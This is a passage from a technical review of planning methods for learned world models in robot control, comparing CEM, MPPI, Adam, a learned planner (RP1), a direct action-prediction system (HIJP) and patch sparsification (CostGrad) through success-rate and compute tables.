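Replanning raised CEM's success by 18 points on PointMaze, 22 on Wall and 4 on Push-T (two episodes). Each new planning call gives the agent both another search and a fresh observation, so these gains don't measure search error. Even the best plan under the model can fail if the agent executes all of it while the model's predictions drift from the actual states.

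### A model trained for gradient planning

Gradient descent might do better on a model that makes the cost smoother. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, fine-tuned DINO-WM on inputs altered to make its predictions worse:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\delta_a}\bigl\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

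Here f is the world model, z′ is the latent state that actually followed, and δ is a small change to the state or the action, within a fixed limit. A single gradient step approximates the worst change, and the model learns to predict the original outcome despite it. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the actions, so the planning cost has fewer local minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

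The experiments also included Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each action value. The table gives success rates with replanning.

| Model | Planner | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | Plain gradient descent | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| Original DINO-WM | Adam | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Original DINO-WM | CEM | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| After adversarial training | Plain gradient descent | 66% | 50% | 14% |
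| After adversarial training | Adam | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| After adversarial training | CEM | 92% | 98% | 94% |

Parthasarathy and colleagues compare Adam on the adversarially trained model with CEM on the original one, and Adam leads by 4 points on PointMaze and 12 on Wall. But CEM also improves on the adversarially trained model, where it ties with Adam on Push-T and Wall and leads by 4 points on PointMaze. Adversarial training therefore brought gradient planning roughly level with CEM, and Adam's apparent lead came from testing the two planners on different models.

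Even on the same model, the planners may not have minimised the same cost. Adam used a weighted sum of the distances at all predicted steps, whereas the pseudocode for CEM uses only the distance at the last step. On PointMaze and Wall, the weight doubles with every step. In the example with the door, the weighted cost would be 10.1 for the detour and 4.7 for the plan that stops at the wall, so the plan that gets stuck would still score better. Adam nevertheless reached 94% on Wall, perhaps because many goals 25 steps away need only a short detour.

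With the original model, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam raised success on Wall from 12% to 80%, so part of the deficit that Zhou and colleagues found probably came from using plain gradient descent. When the agent executed a single plan, however, Adam still fell far short of CEM on the same model, reaching 54% on Push-T compared with 78% for CEM, and 24% on PointMaze compared with 90%.

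Gradient planning also depended heavily on its initial action sequence. Starting from a trained network's output instead of random noise lowered Adam's success rate on Wall with replanning from 80% to 32% with the original model and from 94% to 48% with the new one. A planner that reliably found the best plan would be much less sensitive to its starting point.

In two tasks, a robot arm rearranges a rope or a pile of particles. Results are measured by Chamfer distance, which is lower when the points of the final shape are closer to those of the goal shape. Adversarial training improved plain gradient descent on both tasks. On the particle task, it lowered gradient descent's distance from 0.30 to 0.24 but raised CEM's from 0.22 to 0.28. Gradient descent therefore beat CEM on the adversarially trained model, but CEM on the original model still had the lowest distance.

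The effect of a second training method also depends on the planner. This method executes the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and trains the model on the outcomes. After this training, CEM's success rate with a single plan per episode rose from 78% to 90% on Push-T but fell from 90% to 62% on PointMaze.

The reproduction of DINO-WM also gives an idea of how uncertain all these figures are. Parthasarathy and colleagues reached only 32% with a single CEM plan on Wall, where Zhou and colleagues had reported 74%. Most of the gaps between CEM and Adam with replanning are much smaller than this 42-point difference.

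Adding gradients to CEM didn't help on Push-T, where GradCEM with 50 candidates did slightly worse than plain CEM with 300. If both ran 30 iterations, and a gradient takes as much computation as three evaluations, GradCEM used the equivalent of about 10,500 evaluations per plan and CEM used 9,000. In frozen TD-MPC2 models, gradient refinement helped most on bodies with many joints, such as the humanoid and the dog, whereas a Push-T plan has only 50 values to optimize.

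In the same test, MPPI had a success rate of 2% on Push-T with every model, but it used only five samples per planning call. It was unlikely to find a good plan with so few samples and 50 values to choose, so this result can't be used to rank it against CEM.

### CEM, MPPI and Adam with two costs

Sommer and Schilling compare planners much more fairly. They froze two latent world models trained without rewards, LeWorldModel and PLDM, and varied the planner and the cost function separately. Every plan has five model steps of five actions each, and the agent executes all 25 actions before replanning.

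CEM and MPPI each run 30 iterations of 300 candidates, or 9,000 rollouts per plan. Adam improves 300 sequences in parallel for ten steps (100 sequences for 30 steps in TwoRoom) and returns the one with the lowest cost. This takes 3,000 forward and backward passes. If each pair of passes again counts as three rollouts, the three planners use about the same amount of computation.

The first cost is the squared latent distance to the goal. The second is a learned critic that estimates the number of steps left to the goal, much as Singh's network does. The critic learns from the same dataset by temporal-difference updates like those that train TD-MPC's terminal value. Unlike the squared distance, which is symmetric, it can assign different costs to going from A to B and from B to A.

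Each cell gives the success rate in percent, first with latent distance and then with the critic. The last column shows RP1, Sommer and Schilling's own learned planner, which uses only the critic. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must match a target pose to within 0.1 radians (loose) or 0.05 radians (tight). In Cube, a robot arm must move a cube to a target position.

| Task | Model | CEM | MPPI | Adam | RP1 |
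|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | LeWorldModel | 84 → 100 | 71 → 95 | 95 → 96 | 100 |
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | PLDM | 93 → 100 | 64 → 96 | 91 → 94 | 98 |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | LeWorldModel | 13 → 73 | 20 → 68 | 24 → 68 | 99 |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | PLDM | 52 → 49 | 33 → 53 | 42 → 53 | 94 |
| Reacher, loose | LeWorldModel | 99 → 88 | 90 → 89 | 94 → 93 | 100 |
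| Reacher, loose | PLDM | 97 → 75 | 89 → 86 | 94 → 93 | 99 |
| Reacher, tight | LeWorldModel | 80 → 63 | 69 → 70 | 66 → 72 | 95 |
| Reacher, tight | PLDM | 80 → 56 | 63 → 65 | 66 → 69 | 87 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | LeWorldModel | 74 → 80 | 57 → 67 | 74 → 77 | 93 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | PLDM | 63 → 75 | 60 → 65 | 63 → 66 | 85 |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | LeWorldModel | 58 → 78 | 46 → 58 | 57 → 71 | 85 |
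| Cube, goal 100 steps away | PLDM | 59 → 69 | 47 → 53 | 55 → 57 | 84 |

CEM beats MPPI in 11 of the 12 rows with latent distance, by 12 points on average, but in only seven with the critic, where its average lead is 3 points. CEM seems to search better with the same number of samples, at least with these settings. MPPI used a temperature of 0.5 for both objectives, although squared feature distances and numbers of steps can have very different scales, so a better temperature might have narrowed the gap.

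Between CEM and Adam the difference nearly disappears. CEM leads by 2.5 points on average with latent distance, and the two tie with the critic. This is very different from the one-shot results on DINO-WM, partly because Adam here starts from hundreds of sequences instead of one. If only 2% of random starts led to a good plan, 300 starts would include at least one of them 99.8% of the time. (The world models differ too, so the number of starts may not explain all of the improvement.)

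The cost function often matters more than the choice among these three planners. On distant TwoRoom goals with LeWorldModel, replacing the distance with the critic raised CEM's success by 60 points, while switching planners under the critic changed it by at most 5. These goals are four times as far away as the rollout reaches, so the cost function has to score plans that end well short of the goal. The critic also helped all three planners on Cube. The improvements there look smaller partly because an arm that doesn't move succeeds in 56% of episodes with near goals and 45% with distant ones.

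On Reacher, the critic lowered CEM's success by 18 points on average and barely changed MPPI's or Adam's. With latent distance instead of the critic, CEM was the best of the three, so it can search this model well. Perhaps the critic overrates some plans, and CEM finds more of them because its search error is smaller. Comparing the critic's scores for the final plans with their real outcomes would test this.

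### A planner that uses nine rollouts

RP1 replaces the fixed rules of CEM and Adam with an update rule that it learns. A planning call works like this:

1. Start with a plan in which every action is zero.
2. Roll the plan through the world model and let the critic estimate the remaining cost.
3. Calculate the gradient of that cost with respect to every action.
4. Give the plan, the cost and the gradient to a small network, which outputs a change to the plan.
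5. Apply the change, limit each action to 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated actions, and repeat from step 2 until the network has made eight changes.

The network doesn't receive the current state or the goal directly, so it has to learn a general way to improve plans. Sommer and Schilling train it on the critic's cost after these eight changes, differentiating that cost through the frozen world model.

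When both planners use the same world model and critic, RP1 beats CEM in 10 of the 12 rows and by 18 points on average, using nine rollouts instead of 9,000. On Cube, where a plan has 125 values, it leads by 8 to 14 points. Because the model and critic are shared, this gap is a lower bound on how many points CEM loses by choosing suboptimal plans.

But it probably isn't a lower bound on CEM's search error. RP1 may find plans that the critic scores better, or plans that score worse but work better in the environment. Its plans start at zero, change only eight times and stay within the range of demonstrated actions, which could keep them away from states where the model is wrong. CEM had plenty of room to move in 30 iterations. On the theory section's shared slope at D = 125, it would shift each mean by 4.5 initial standard deviations. CEM's losses on Cube are therefore more likely to come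 from local optima and errors in the critic or the model than from stopping too soon.

Tuning also favoured the learned planner. For each combination of task, distance and model, Sommer and Schilling chose among 36 pairs of saved planners and critics by running 43,200 episodes in the simulator. They then tested the chosen pair on other episodes. The hand-designed planners used settings from earlier work, with no sweep over their budgets.

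A learned update rule doesn't always produce good plans. L2O-MPC, an older method that learns to imitate MPPI run with a larger budget, reached 93% success on distant TwoRoom goals with LeWorldModel, but on Cube with PLDM it did no better than an arm that stays still.

RP1 also exploits errors in the model. In some failed Cube episodes with LeWorldModel, the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to it. After Sommer and Schilling retrained the models on RP1's episodes and then retrained the planner, success on near goals rose from 93% to 95% with LeWorldModel and from 85% to 93% with PLDM.

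### Acting without a search

*Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du et al., 2026) replaces the search entirely. Its system, HIJP, trains a network to predict the next action from the current latent state and the goal. To produce a five-step plan, the network proposes an action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the network proposes the next action from that predicted state.

The comparison covered four tasks with goals 10, 25, 50 and 75 steps away, using 50 episodes for each combination. On average, HIJP reached 86.8%, compared with 70.9% for LeWorldModel and 78.0% for DINO-WM, which both search at run time. These averages compare whole systems, because HIJP trains its image encoder and world model together with its action network. Training on actions isn't enough by itself, since two other systems that also learn to predict actions but still search scored 67.1% and 48.4%.

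LeWorldModel with CEM search reached 88% of Push-T goals 25 steps away, and HIJP reached 80%. For goals 75 steps away, LeWorldModel reached 12% and HIJP 42%. HIJP's advantage on the farther goals may come from training its action network on pairs of states at varying distances apart.

Du and colleagues also ran CEM on HIJP's own representations. In the hardest setting, CEM's executed actions were jerkier than the direct method's. This comparison removes the difference in training, but smoothness is weak evidence of a plan's quality, because a cost that measures only the final distance to the goal doesn't penalize jerky motion.

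Another baseline gives a clearer lower bound on the total shortfall. A policy trained to imitate the dataset's actions, with no world model and no planning, reached every TwoRoom goal at all four distances. LeWorldModel with CEM averaged 74% there, so it lost at least 26 points to some mix of search, ranking and truncation error.

### The computation in one plan

A common setting for CEM, which Sommer and Schilling also use, needs

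$$300\ \text{candidates}\times30\ \text{iterations}\times5\ \text{steps}=45{,}000$$

model steps for one plan. A graphics processor can run the 300 candidates side by side, so only 150 of these steps have to follow one another.

| Planner | Rollouts per plan | Model steps per plan | Steps that run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM or MPPI | 9,000 | 45,000 | 150 |
| Adam, 300 starts | 3,000 | 15,000, plus as many backward | 50, plus as many backward |
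| RP1 | 9 | 45, plus 40 backward | 45, plus 40 backward |
| HIJP | 1 | 5, plus 5 action predictions | 5, plus 5 action predictions |

Planning time falls by much less than the number of model steps. RP1 needs a thousandth of CEM's rollouts, but a single RP1 planner runs only 13 times faster on one graphics processor. With 50 planners running on that processor at once, RP1 is 67 times faster, because the candidates then have to share the hardware. HIJP plans 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than LeWorldModel's search, depending on the setting.

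Sampling is faster than gradient planning with small world models but slower with large ones. Gradient refinement slowed planning in TD-MPC2, whose networks are small enough that the processor could score extra candidates in almost no extra time. DINO-WM processes about 200 patches at every step, so scoring a large batch of candidates takes noticeably longer. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that gradient planning on the adversarially trained model took about a tenth of CEM's time.

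Zhou and colleagues report 53 seconds for one CEM plan with 100 candidates and ten iterations, and 0.014 seconds to predict one step for 32 candidates. At that speed, the plan's 1,000 rollouts would take about 2 seconds if each had five steps, so either the timed plan was much longer or most of the time went to something other than predictions. A simulator for ropes and particles takes 3 seconds per step, so the same 5,000 steps would take more than four hours if it ran them one at a time.

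Another way to save time is to reduce the computation each prediction needs. *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (Xu and Grefenstette, 2026) uses a DINO-WM-type model that divides the image into 256 patches and plans six steps ahead. With the usual CEM settings, one plan requires 300 × 30 × 6 × 256, or about 14 million, patch predictions.

Their method, CostGrad, first predicts one step with all the patches and calculates how strongly each one affects the distance to the goal. It keeps the half with the largest gradients, and CEM then rolls out and compares only those. The selection takes 27.5 milliseconds per planning call and needs no retraining. Halving the patches made planning 2.6 times faster, with these success rates:

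| Task | All patches | Half, chosen by CostGrad | Half, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 88.2% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| Wall | 84.7% | 92.0% | 67.0% |
| Push-T | 62.4% | 65.2% | 41.3% |
| Meta-World | 58.7% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

CostGrad lost 2 points on PointMaze and gained on the other three tasks, although the differences on PointMaze and Push-T are well within the spread between evaluation runs. Dropping patches changes the cost, so the same CEM settings can give better results with less information. Xu and Grefenstette suggest that background patches add noise to the distance, in which case dropping them would reduce ranking error. The simpler cost may also be easier to search, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from success rates. Keeping fewer than about a quarter of the patches made success fall sharply.

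Halving the number of CEM iterations on Wall hardly affected success, which was 84.7% after 30 iterations and 84.4% after 15 with all the patches. That fits the theory, in which 15 iterations at D = 50 can already move each mean by 3.5 initial standard deviations. As with the seated humanoid, though, a flat curve doesn't rule out a much better plan elsewhere. With half the patches and 15 iterations, planning time fell from 88.6 seconds to about 17, and success stayed at 92.0%.

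Planning with fewer patches lowers performance on some models. In the predictor used for these results, the action adjusts the processing inside every layer. Xu and Grefenstette also trained predictors that attach the action to each patch at the input. With all the patches, these planned as well as the first predictor, scoring 85.1% on Wall. With half the patches, they fell to 80.0%, and choosing the patches at random worked as well as CostGrad.
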